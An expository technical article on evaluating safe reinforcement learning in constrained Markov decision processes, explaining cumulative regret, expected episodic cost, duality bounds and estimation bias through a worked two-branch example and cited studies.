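# Cumulative regret and expected cost as evaluation measures for safe reinforcement learning in constrained Markov decision processes

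## The decision problem, its cost budget and a small example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or overheating, within a limit. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which reward and harm are separate signals.

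Researchers who compare algorithms for CMDPs commonly report cumulative regret, which measures how much less reward an algorithm earned than the best policy that stays within the cost limit, and expected cost, which measures how much harm its policies do on average. They also report how much both figures vary when they retrain the algorithm from scratch. Defining these measures requires an exact statement of the problem.

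### States, actions and the budget

A CMDP has a set of states, which describe the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. At each step, the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a), incurs a cost c(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). An episode is one pass through the task. Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon, and starts in a state drawn from a fixed probability distribution μ.

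A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting. For each state and each step it gives a probability to every available action. If it always puts probability 1 on a single action, the policy is deterministic; otherwise it is randomised. Two numbers summarise what happens to an agent that follows π for a whole episode:

V(π) = the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, the expected value

C(π) = the average of c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H, the expected episodic cost

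Both averages run over the chance in the environment and the chance in the policy itself. The budget d is the largest expected episodic cost allowed (papers also call it a limit, bound or threshold). A policy is safe if C(π) ≤ d and unsafe if C(π) > d. The task is then:

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The highest expected value that any safe policy reaches is the optimal safe value.

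The budget applies to the total cost over an episode, so an agent may incur a high cost at one step and offset it with lower costs at others. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a drone that can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not an empty battery. A limit on each step would also forbid the burst.

Papers formulate this problem differently. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, let the task run forever instead of stopping at H, and use a discount factor to give later steps less weight. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, minimise a loss where others maximise a reward, which changes the sign of the objective but not the constraint.

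### An example with two branches

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) uses a CMDP small enough to solve by hand. Each episode has two steps. At the first step, whatever the agent does, it moves to the "costly state" with probability p or the "free state" with probability 1 − p. At the second step it chooses action A or B, and the episode ends. In the costly state, A gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, and B gives no reward at no cost. In the free state, A gives no reward at a cost of 1, and B gives a reward of 1 at no cost. The experiments use p = 0.9 and d = 0.1.

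Two features describe each state: how far the episode has got, and which of the two branches the agent is on. The branch matters for reward but not for cost, because A at the second step costs 1 on either branch. (The learning algorithm that Simão and colleagues propose, also called AlwaysSafe, relies on knowing the cost side of the problem in advance.)

The optimum takes a few lines. In the free state there is never a reason to choose A, so the best policy always chooses B there and collects the free reward. That leaves one number to settle, the probability x of choosing A in the costly state. The agent reaches that state in 90% of episodes, so

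C(π) = 0.9x

V(π) = 0.9x + 0.1

The 0.1 in the second line is the free reward, which the agent reaches in the other 10% of episodes. Value rises with x, so the optimal policy uses the largest x that satisfies 0.9x ≤ 0.1, which is x = d/p = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. It therefore takes the costly action about one time in nine when it has the chance. Its expected cost is 0.1, equal to the budget, and its expected value is 0.2, the optimal safe value. On average, one episode in ten costs 1 and the other nine cost 0, so no single episode costs 0.1.

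Comparing the two formulas gives a relation that makes the example unusually easy to read. For every policy that takes the free reward,

V(π) = C(π) + 0.1.

Beyond the first 0.1 of reward, each additional unit of reward requires one additional unit of cost. A policy with an expected value of 0.25 therefore has an expected cost of at least 0.15, which is over budget.

### Solving a CMDP when the model is known

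An agent that knows P, r and c has nothing to learn and can compute the best policy directly. The difficulty is that expected value is not a linear function of the policy's action probabilities, since a change at an early step alters which states come later. The standard remedy is to work with a different set of unknowns. The occupancy measure of a policy, q(h, s, a), is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. In these terms both totals are simple weighted sums over all steps, states and actions:

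V(π) = Σ q(h, s, a) · r(s, a)

C(π) = Σ q(h, s, a) · c(s, a)

An arbitrary table of numbers will not do as an occupancy measure, because the probabilities have to be consistent with the way the environment moves. They must be non-negative. At step 1, the entries for each state must add up to that state's starting probability μ(s). At each later step, the total probability of being in a state must equal the probability that flows into it from the step before:

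Σ q(h, s, a) over actions a = Σ P(s | s′, a′) · q(h − 1, s′, a′) over previous states s′ and actions a′

These conditions and the budget are all linear, so maximising V(π) under them is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. According to Efroni and colleagues, Eitan Altman showed in 1999 that linear programming yields the optimal policy of a CMDP. Dividing each entry of the solution by the total for its state and step gives the policy, so the probability of action a in state s at step h is q(h, s, a) / Σ q(h, s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

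In the example, only the second step matters, and it has four unknowns. The two entries for the costly state must sum to 0.9 and the two for the free state to 0.1. The entries for A, the only ones that incur a cost, may sum to at most 0.1. The best solution puts 0.1 on A and 0.8 on B in the costly state, and 0 on A and 0.1 on B in the free state. The probability of A in the costly state is then 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.111, as before.

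The program needs a variable for every combination of state, action and step, and Efroni and colleagues expect the computation to become impractical when the state space is large. For a robot with camera input, nobody can even write the program down, so the optimal safe value is usually known only for small test problems.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In an ordinary Markov decision process, with a reward and no budget, some deterministic policy is always optimal. With a budget, the optimal policy may not be deterministic. The example has few enough deterministic policies to list them all.

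| Action in the costly state | Action in the free state | Expected cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A | A | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | B | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | A | 0.1 | 0 |

Only the last two rows are within the budget of 0.1. The better of them earns 0.1, half the optimal safe value, at an expected cost of 0. Among policies that take the free reward, deterministic ones have an expected cost of either 0 or 0.9, and only randomised ones can have an expected cost in between.

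The linear program shows how general this is. A linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner of the set of allowed solutions, and the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* explain that a corner has at most as many positive entries as the program has constraints. Without a budget there is one constraint per state, which allows one action in each. The budget adds a constraint, which allows one more positive entry and therefore a second action in one state. In the example that state is the costly one. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* similarly proves that, in tasks that run indefinitely and count long-run averages, the agent never needs to randomise in more states than there are constraints.

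Bellman's principle of optimality, which most reinforcement learning methods rely on, can also fail under a budget. The principle holds that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached, so one can solve a problem backwards from its last step. In the example, an agent that started in the costly state with a budget of 0.1 would choose A with probability 0.1. The optimal policy for the full problem chooses A there with probability 0.111, because the budget limits the expected cost over both branches and the free branch incurs none. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a CMDP can have a unique optimal policy that violates the principle.

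For the same reason, the best policy can depend on where episodes tend to start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the immediate step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main objective and −1 on a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, and being on the right earns 1 on both. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, its best policy there is to stay with probability 2/3, but if it always starts on the left, it must always stay.

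Subtracting the cost from the reward with a fixed weight λ gives an ordinary problem, but no choice of λ singles out the optimal x of 0.111 in the example. Action A in the costly state is then worth 1 − λ. With λ below 1, the agent always takes it, at an expected cost of 0.9. With λ above 1, the agent never takes it and earns only 0.1. At λ = 1, every value of x is equally good, because V(π) = C(π) + 0.1 for every policy that takes the free reward. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right weight solves a CMDP the "scalarization fallacy". It allows an exception for extreme thresholds, which the example also has, since a deterministic policy is optimal when the budget is 0, or 0.9 and above. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) construct another problem in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the optimal policy.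 They instead keep updating the weight as the agent acts and include it in the agent's state.

Randomised behaviour is sometimes undesirable. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) illustrates this with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and the 2020 blog post points out that random decisions are hard to explain or account for. But ruling out randomness can lower the reward and makes the best policy harder to compute. Finding the best deterministic policy within an expected-cost budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, although the 2024 paper shows that efficient approximation is possible. Regret is normally measured against the best policy of any kind, including randomised ones, so in the example even a perfectly safe deterministic agent accumulates regret.

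### Training in a simulator and learning in the real environment

The constraint C(π) ≤ d applies to one policy, but a learning agent goes through many. Simão and colleagues say that which of them must satisfy it depends on where the agent learns. Often the agent trains in a simulator that its designers assume to be perfect. It can then exceed the budget any number of times during training, and only the policy finally deployed must be safe. If the agent instead learns in the real environment, its early mistakes do real damage, so every policy it executes must be safe.

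Tangri and Calliess (2026) mention in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that unsafe experiments in a simulator carry no real risk, and that simulated experience is often cheaper and faster by orders of magnitude. The weakness of training in a simulator is the assumption that it is accurate. Suppose a simulator of the example had p = 0.8 where the true value is 0.9. Training in it would give x = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, with an expected cost of exactly 0.1 in the simulator but 0.1125 in reality, so the agent would exceed the budget even though it had solved its training problem perfectly.

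Despite this gap, *SPiDR* (2025) requires a policy learned purely in simulation to meet the real budget on its first deployment. Tangri and Calliess add a test between simulation and deployment. They use data that an existing safe policy has gathered in the real environment to compute an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost, and deploy the new policy only if the bound is within the limit. A poor simulator increases the amount of data the test requires but does not weaken the guarantee.

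For an agent that learns in the real environment over K episodes with policies π₁, …, π_K, the requirement becomes C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K. Wendl and colleagues tolerate poor reward during learning but require safety throughout. An agent that knows nothing about costs cannot meet this requirement, because it has no basis for choosing a safe first policy. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume that it starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe. In the example, knowing that B always has zero cost would be enough, because the agent could start by always choosing B and earn a reward of 0.1 per episode while it estimates p.

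Many algorithms let the agent exceed the budget while it learns. Efroni and colleagues, for example, require only that the total excess grow more slowly than the number of episodes. According to *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), it is typically impossible in deep reinforcement learning to guarantee that the agent never executes an unsafe policy during training, so researchers often care about both the violations accumulated during training and the expected violations of the final policy.

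## Regret against the best policy that meets the budget

Regret adds up how far each policy that an agent executes falls short of the optimal safe value, written V* from here on. The gap in episode k is

gap_k = V* − V(π_k)

and the regret of a run is the sum of the gaps over its K episodes:

Regret(K) = gap_1 + gap_2 + … + gap_K

In the two-branch example, V* is 0.2. An agent that always chooses B has an expected value of 0.1, so its gap is 0.1 in every episode and its regret after 1,000 episodes is 100.

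The gap uses expected values, so a lucky or unlucky episode does not change it. Regret still varies from run to run because the policies depend on the data the agent happens to collect. For tasks that run forever, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) instead subtracts the rewards the agent actually receives, so luck directly affects the total. Efroni and colleagues use losses, so they reverse the subtraction to ensure that a positive gap still means a worse policy.

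Papers also differ in which episodes they count. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that runs its current policy once per round and also gathers extra data at every step to learn a useful description of the states. Each round takes 2H + 1 trajectories, but only one of them counts towards the regret. With H = 10, the regret leaves out 20 of every 21 trajectories, so it is not directly comparable with a regret that includes them all.

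### Why the comparator must meet the budget

The comparator is the policy that earns V*, because only the optimal safe value gives an agent that has solved the CMDP a regret of zero. In the example, the best policy of any kind, safe or unsafe, always takes the costly action in the costly state and earns 1.0. Measured against that policy, an agent that had solved the CMDP would still have a regret of 0.8 per episode, or 800 over 1,000 episodes, and no amount of learning would reduce it. If the comparator were instead the best deterministic safe policy, which earns 0.1, the same agent would have a regret of −100 over 1,000 episodes.

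The comparator changes when the problem changes between episodes. If the rewards vary, *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) compares the learner with the single safe policy that would have done best over the whole run. If the constraints can also change arbitrarily, *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) measures regret against a fraction of the unconstrained optimum.

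### What a growth rate says about average performance

Theoretical papers usually prove an upper limit on how fast regret grows with K. If an agent never improves, its regret grows in proportion to K. Growth is sublinear if it is slower than this, so that the average gap, Regret(K)/K, shrinks towards zero. (This reading assumes that the gaps are not negative, which can fail, as shown below.)

Regret most commonly grows with the square root of K. An agent with a regret of 10 after 100 episodes would then have a regret of about 100 after 10,000, and its average gap would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Halving the average gap takes four times as many episodes. Yu and colleagues describe this rate as optimal up to logarithmic factors when an algorithm must control regret and violation together. For their harder problem, Liu and colleagues prove a slower rate of K to the power 3/4, at which halving the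 average gap takes 16 times as many episodes.

An average does not show when the losses occurred. Suppose one agent in the example has a gap of 0.02 in each of 1,000 episodes. Another follows the optimal policy in 900 episodes and, in the other 100, a safe policy that earns nothing because it chooses B in the costly state and A in the free state. Both have a regret of 20. The second agent's 100 bad episodes may come at the start, as is normal for a learner, or at the end, in which case its final policy earns nothing.

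Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, make this criticism for reinforcement learning without a budget. Their example is drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects can produce the same regret. They also show that bad episodes can continue forever. Suppose an agent executes the useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the optimal policy otherwise. After 10,000 episodes it has had 100 bad ones and a regret of 20, which fits a square-root rate exactly. Dann and colleagues show that some of this is unavoidable. In a choice between two options with unknown average rewards, an algorithm can guarantee sublinear expected regret only if it keeps trying both indefinitely, because the option it has given up on might be the better one.

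Uniform-PAC ("probably approximately correct") is a stricter criterion. It requires that, with high probability and for every tolerance ε at once, the number of episodes in which the policy falls more than ε short of optimal stays below a limit that grows only polynomially in 1/ε. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), any such guarantee also implies a regret bound. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends the criterion to CMDPs by also counting the episodes whose cost is more than ε over budget. In a test on a simple CMDP, the paper's algorithm converged to an optimal policy, while the baselines oscillated in performance and violated the constraint.

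The stricter guarantee comes with a weaker regret bound. Kitamura and colleagues prove a rate of K to the power 6/7, and at that rate halving the average gap takes 128 times as many episodes. *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even an algorithm that satisfies uniform-PAC can execute a very bad policy in some late episode. Anyone who plans to deploy the last policy therefore needs to evaluate it separately.

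### Unsafe policies can have negative gaps

Without a budget, no policy can beat the comparator, so the gap is never negative. In a CMDP, an unsafe policy can earn more than V*, which makes its gap negative. Two learners in the example show how this affects the total.

The first learner is optimistic. It has correctly estimated that the agent reaches the costly state with probability 0.9, but its data are also consistent with any value between 0.8 and 1. Many learning algorithms plan with the most favourable value that fits their data, because this encourages them to explore. Here that value is 0.8, since a rarer costly state leaves more of the budget for each visit. The learner therefore arrives at the same policy as the agent trained in the inaccurate simulator. That policy takes the costly action with probability 0.125, and has a true expected cost of 0.1125 and an expected value of 0.2125.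 The gap is −0.0125, so if the learner keeps this policy for 1,000 episodes, its regret is −12.5.

The second learner is cautious and uses a simplified model that ignores which branch the agent is on, because the branch does not affect cost. It must therefore choose A with the same probability in both states, and the budget limits that probability to 0.1. In the costly state it collects 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the free state it chooses B with probability 0.9 and collects 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Its expected value is 0.18 at an expected cost of 0.1, so its gap is 0.02 and its regret after 1,000 episodes is 20.

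| Policy | Chance of A in the costly state | Chance of A in the free state | Expected value | Expected cost | Regret after 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal safe policy | 0.111 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Optimistic learner | 0.125 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 | −12.5 |
| Cautious learner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 20 |

Ranked by regret alone, the optimistic learner comes first, ahead even of the optimal policy, because it breaks the constraint. Simão and colleagues set negative gaps to zero before adding them up, which raises the optimistic learner's regret from −12.5 to 0, still lower than the cautious learner's 20. Under either definition, the ranking is misleading unless the expected costs are reported with it. Whether good episodes may offset bad ones in a total is a separate question that also applies to cost.

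Simão and colleagues' experiments include both kinds of learner. In a three-state task, OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, reached expected values above the optimal safe value by exceeding the budget. In the two-branch example, one version of AlwaysSafe was meant to switch from the cautious policy to a better one once the better one passed a safety test, but it never switched. With a constant gap of 0.02, its regret would grow in proportion to K, although it never violated the constraint.

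Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) report a much larger case in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*. They study a contextual bandit, which is simpler than a full CMDP. The learner makes one decision per episode, after seeing the current conditions. In one test, it reads the weather forecast and picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building, trying to minimise energy use while keeping average discomfort within 10 kelvin-hours a day. Kelvin-hours combine how far and for how long the temperature leaves the comfort range. The algorithm weights discomfort when it compares schedules. When the researchers capped that weight at 0.1, which is too low for this task, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours a day, almost three times the budget. The average loss was 0.057, against 0.099 for the best policy within the budget, which gives a regret of about −840 over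 the run's 20,000 rounds.

### How far a policy can beat the comparator

A policy can gain only a limited amount by going over budget, and the limit follows from how the optimal safe value V*(b) depends on the budget b. Raising b never lowers V*(b), because every policy that was safe before is still safe.

The curve V*(b) is also concave, which means that its slope never increases as b grows. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its expected cost and expected value are each halfway between those of the two policies. The curve therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points.

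Now draw a straight line that touches the curve at the actual budget d. Because the curve is concave, it lies on or below this line everywhere. The slope of the line is the optimal multiplier, λ*. It is the price of the constraint, the extra value that each additional unit of budget would buy near d. A policy π with an expected cost of C(π) cannot earn more than V*(C(π)), so

V(π) ≤ V*(C(π)) ≤ V* + λ* · (C(π) − d).

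The excess of a policy is the amount by which its expected cost is over the budget, or zero if the policy is safe. Since C(π) − d is never larger than the excess, and λ* is never negative,

V(π) − V* ≤ λ* · excess(π).

This is the duality bound, which Pandit and colleagues prove in the equivalent form for losses. A policy can outperform the comparator by at most the multiplier times the policy's excess, so a safe policy, which has no excess, cannot outperform it.

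In the example, V*(b) = b + 0.1 for budgets up to 0.9, so the slope is 1 and λ* = 1. The optimistic learner has an excess of 0.0125 and beats the comparator by exactly 0.0125, the most that the bound allows. In the thermostat experiment, the multiplier is 0.31, and the excess of 19 kelvin-hours is about 0.21 on the paper's cost scale of 0 to 1. The bound therefore allows a gain of about 0.065 per round, and the actual gain was 0.042.

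Adding the bound up over a run gives

Regret(K) ≥ −λ* · (total excess over the K episodes).

Negative regret therefore proves that the agent exceeded the budget. If λ* = 1 and the regret is −12.5, the total excess was at least 12.5. An agent with positive regret may also have exceeded the budget. If an agent in the example always chose A in the free state and chose A with probability 0.1 in the costly state, its expected cost would be 0.19, almost twice the budget, and its expected value would be only 0.09.

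Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a definition under which negative gaps cannot occur. They describe each policy by its excess over the budget and by how far its value falls short of the best policy's under a budget relaxed by that excess. An unsafe policy is therefore compared with policies that are allowed the same cost. The optimistic learner scores 0.0125 and 0, because it exceeds the budget but no policy with its cost has a higher value. The cautious learner meets the budget but falls short in value, so it scores 0 and 0.02.

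### Slater's condition

The duality bound is of little use if λ* is enormous. Slater's condition rules this out. It requires that at least one policy be strictly inside the budget, with an expected cost of at most d − m for some margin m greater than zero. Call that policy π_s. Putting it into the inequality for V(π) gives V(π_s) ≤ V* − λ* · m, and therefore

λ* ≤ (V* − V(π_s)) / m.

If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the difference in value is at most H, so λ* is at most H/m. In the example, always choosing B has zero cost and a margin of 0.1. The first formula gives (0.2 − 0.1)/0.1 = 1, which is the exact value of λ*. The looser bound H/m gives 2/0.1 = 20.

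Algorithms that adjust a weight on the cost as they learn use this limit to cap the weight. Liu and colleagues set the cap at 2H/m. If the cap is below λ*, as in the thermostat run, the penalty can never become large enough to keep the agent within the budget. Caps derived from Slater's condition avoid this problem but can be far higher than necessary. In one test by Pandit and colleagues, the cap was about 700, while the true multiplier was 6.04.

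Kitamura and colleagues call Slater's condition mild, and it usually is. It fails when the budget equals the lowest cost any policy can reach, such as a budget of 0 in the two-branch problem. Regret is still well defined then, because it requires only that some safe policy exist. Stradi and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves square-root regret and violation without Slater's condition if the constraints follow a fixed distribution.

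### The same agent under other budgets and starting states

Computing regret requires V*, so in practice the measure is limited to small test problems, and studies of larger problems use substitutes. V* is also specific to one budget and one distribution of starting states.

The budget affects regret in two opposite ways. A tighter budget lowers the comparator's value, which reduces the regret of a fixed policy. In the example, always choosing B has a gap of 0.5 when the budget is 0.5, but only 0.1 when the budget is 0.1. For a learning algorithm, a tighter budget can also make the task harder, because smaller errors are enough to exceed it.

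Pandit and colleagues measured the combined effect with a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. In each episode, the learner sees the drone's starting state and payload and picks one of six controllers to bring it to a height of one metre. The loss is the tracking error, and the cost is how far the drone overshoots the target height. The most careful choice of controllers overshoots by about 0.44 cm on average, and the choice that ignores the constraint by about 2.0 cm. The researchers ran their algorithm five times at each of four budgets between 0.5 and 2 cm, for 20,000 rounds, and kept its tuning fixed except for the cap on the weight, which depends on the margin. These are the results at the two ends of the range:

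| Budget on average overshoot | Lowest loss within the budget | Optimal multiplier | Regret after 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 | 104 |

The same algorithm on the same task had 52 times as much regret under the tighter budget (104 rather than 2), even though its comparator there was much worse. The regret of 104 is still only about 0.005 per round, or less than 2% of the best achievable loss. Part of the increase may come from the algorithm's settings, because the cap rises as the margin shrinks and a higher cap makes this algorithm explore more. The sweep therefore does not separate the difficulty of the task from the effect of the cap. Small violations also distort regret much more under a tight budget, since the multipliers imply that each unit of excess can lower measured regret by up to 55 times as much at 0.5 cm as at 2 cm.

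The distribution of starting states has a similar effect. In the example, the agent's first action doesn't matter, so p acts as a starting distribution over the two states at the second step. The policy that takes the costly action with probability 0.111 is optimal for p = 0.9 and has no regret. With p = 0.5, the same policy would have a value of 0.556, while the optimal safe value would be 0.6, so its regret would be about 44 after 1,000 episodes. With p = 1, the policy would exceed the budget and its regret would be negative.

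Tercan and Ozay demonstrate this on a larger problem, a pendulum that the agent must balance upright above water while limiting its time under water and its energy use. They computed the best policy for each of three starting distributions and tested each policy on 100 other random starting distributions. The policy for evenly spread starts was safe and within 0.01 of the optimum in 51% of the tests, compared with 33% for the policy for starts near the upright position and 1% for the policy for starts near the bottom.

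The upright policy failed mostly by becoming unsafe. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little energy to stay there, so its policy can use a lot of energy in positions it rarely reaches and still meet the budget. When episodes start in those positions, the policy goes over budget. Low regret under one starting distribution is therefore weak evidence of low regret under another, and a regret figure means little unless the paper also reports the budget and the starting distribution.

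### Necessary caution counts as regret

An agent that must be safe in every episode cannot try every action that looks promising. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a 2022 proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every episode, even when each episode is a single choice among a few actions. The usual extra assumption is that the agent starts with a known policy whose cost is strictly below the budget.

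Zuo and Stradi describe how an agent can use such a policy. Before each episode it works out a pessimistic estimate w of what the policy it wants to try might cost. If w is above the budget, the agent follows the known policy, whose cost is c₀, with probability

(w − d) / (w − c₀)

and the new policy otherwise. This keeps the expected cost of the combination within the budget even if the pessimistic estimate is correct. Suppose that d = 0.1 and w = 0.2. If the known policy costs nothing, the agent follows it in half of its episodes. If the known policy costs 0.09, the agent follows it in about 91% of them, and it learns about the new policy much more slowly. Whenever the known policy earns less than V*, those episodes add to the regret.

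No algorithm can avoid this price altogether. Let ρ be the largest margin that any policy has, and m the margin of the policy that the agent starts with. Zuo and Stradi prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm that is safe in all episodes has a regret of at least the order of

√K/ρ + 1/(m · ρ).

They also give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The second term, which reflects how little the agent knew at the start, does not grow with K but is inversely proportional to the starting policy's margin.

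Slightly tightening the bound on violation can sharply increase regret. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) considers a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly picks a point and sees only a noisy measurement of how far it is over its limit. The paper defines violation as the largest total excess over the limit in any stretch of consecutive rounds. If the learner keeps violation to the order of √T over T rounds, its worst-case regret must grow linearly. If it accepts violation of the order of √(T log T), square-root regret becomes possible.

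Regret therefore does not distinguish an agent that has to be careful from one that is bad at the task. In the example, an agent that always chooses B because it does not yet know p has a regret of 100 after 1,000 episodes, and so does an agent that knows p but has a faulty planner. Comparing regret is fairer when the algorithms start with the same knowledge and face the same safety requirement.

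However, caution does not always reduce reward. Simão and colleagues also tested a grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and walking close to the edge incurs a cost. OptCMDP violated the constraint for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe stayed within the budget throughout and also had lower regret, because the constraint kept it away from paths that would have earned little reward.

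## Expected episodic cost and how it is estimated

Interpreting regret requires knowing the expected cost of the policies that produced it. An evaluator normally observes only the costs of individual episodes and has to estimate each policy's expected cost from them.

### The cost of a policy and the cost of an episode

The expected episodic cost C(π) is a fixed number for each policy, even one that is never run. A realised cost is the cost of a single episode. In the two-branch example, the optimal policy has an expected cost of 0.1, but each episode has a realised cost of either 0 or 1. The realised cost of one episode therefore does not show whether the policy is safe.

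Expected episodic cost can differ greatly from the cost of a single episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the paper's budget of 25, but each of those 10 episodes incurs four times the budget.

The excess of a policy, max(C(π) − d, 0), depends only on its expected cost. Costs are averaged over episodes before the comparison with the budget d, and reversing these steps can give a different result.

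Safety guarantees usually concern expected cost too. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and samples a finite set of plausible versions of it. The algorithm accepts a policy only if its expected cost is below a slightly tightened budget in every version. With enough versions, at least one is very likely to be close to the real environment, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm executes satisfies C(π) ≤ d.

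The guarantee's probability, 1 − 2δ, is over the randomness of learning and of drawing the versions, while C(π) averages over the randomness within an episode. With δ = 0.025, at least 95% of runs would contain no unsafe policy, but in the two-branch example, about 100 of the 1,000 episodes in such a run could still have a cost of 1.

Vignola and colleagues also distinguish the safety guarantee from the measured cost. Finding an expected cost by averaging would take infinitely many episodes, so they estimate it at each training episode from a limited number of separate evaluation episodes and mark the estimate with a hat, here Ĉ. These estimates are important because the experiments do not meet all of the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a minimum number of sampled versions, which can be large, but the experiments use 30, or 5 when neural networks model the environment. The theorem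 does not cover the neural-network variant, which the researchers used to drive a small remote-controlled race car, so the only evidence that this variant is safe is its measured costs.

### Exact calculation and simulation

An evaluator who knows the model of a small CMDP can compute C(π) exactly rather than estimate it. The evaluator works forward from the starting states, one step at a time, to find the policy's occupancy measure, and calculates C(π) from it. For the optimistic learner, this gives 0.1125.

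When the model is unknown or too large, the evaluator freezes the policy so that it stops learning, runs it for n episodes and averages the realised costs Z:

Ĉ = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_n) / n

This estimate is correct on average, and its typical error is the standard error σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the realised costs. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. If every episode costs 0 or 1, then σ = √(C(π) · (1 − C(π))), which is 0.3 for a policy whose expected cost equals the budget of 0.1.

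Simão and colleagues estimated each policy's cost from 1,000 simulations, although their test problems are small enough for exact calculation. For a policy whose expected cost equals the budget, the standard error is 0.3/√1000, or about 0.0095. The optimistic learner exceeds the budget by 0.0125, only 1.3 times that standard error. Suppose an evaluator calls a policy unsafe only if its estimated cost is so high that a policy at the budget would reach it less than 5% of the time. The threshold is then about 0.116. The optimistic learner's estimate would exceed it a little over a third of the time and fall within the budget about one time in ten. Detecting the learner's excess 80% of the time would take about 3,700 simulations.

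An average over many runs is more precise. Simão and colleagues' curves average 100 runs. If all 100 runs had learned the optimistic learner's policy, the simulation error of the average would be only about 0.001, and the excess would be obvious. In practice, the runs also differ in what they learned, which adds variation that more simulations cannot remove.

Showing that a policy is safe requires a margin in the other direction. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, add an error bound to the estimated cost before comparing it with the limit. For n independent costs with sample variance S² and a range of R, the bound is

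√(2S² · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7R · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

and the true expected cost exceeds the estimate by more than this with probability at most δ. In the example, with 1,000 simulations and δ = 0.05, a policy would pass only if no more than 69 of its simulated episodes cost 1. The optimal policy averages 100 such episodes and would almost never pass. An evaluator who insists on this kind of proof therefore rejects the best safe policy, and an algorithm that has to pass the test must give up some reward.

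### The bias from clipping noisy estimates

The natural estimate of the excess, max(Ĉ − d, 0), is too high on average because setting negative values to zero limits how far the estimate can fall below the true excess, but not how far it can rise above it.

Take a policy exactly at the budget, whose true excess is zero. Ĉ − d is then pure noise, with an approximately normal distribution around zero and a standard deviation s of 0.0095. In half of the evaluations it is negative and clipping turns it into 0. In the other half it is positive, with an average of s · √(2/π), or about 0.8s. The overall average is half of that:

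average false excess = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.0038

Over 1,000 episodes, this adds up to an apparent total excess of 3.8 for a learner that never exceeded the budget. The optimistic learner, which did exceed it, has a true total excess of 12.5.

The bias is largest when a policy's expected cost equals the budget, and it shrinks as the expected cost moves away in either direction. For a policy with an expected cost of 0.09, the average false excess is about 0.0006, and clipping overstates the optimistic learner's excess by about 0.0005. The optimal policy normally uses the whole budget, so a successful algorithm spends most of a long run near the budget, where the bias is largest. The total false excess then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and an algorithm whose true total excess levels off would appear to keep violating the constraint at a constant rate.

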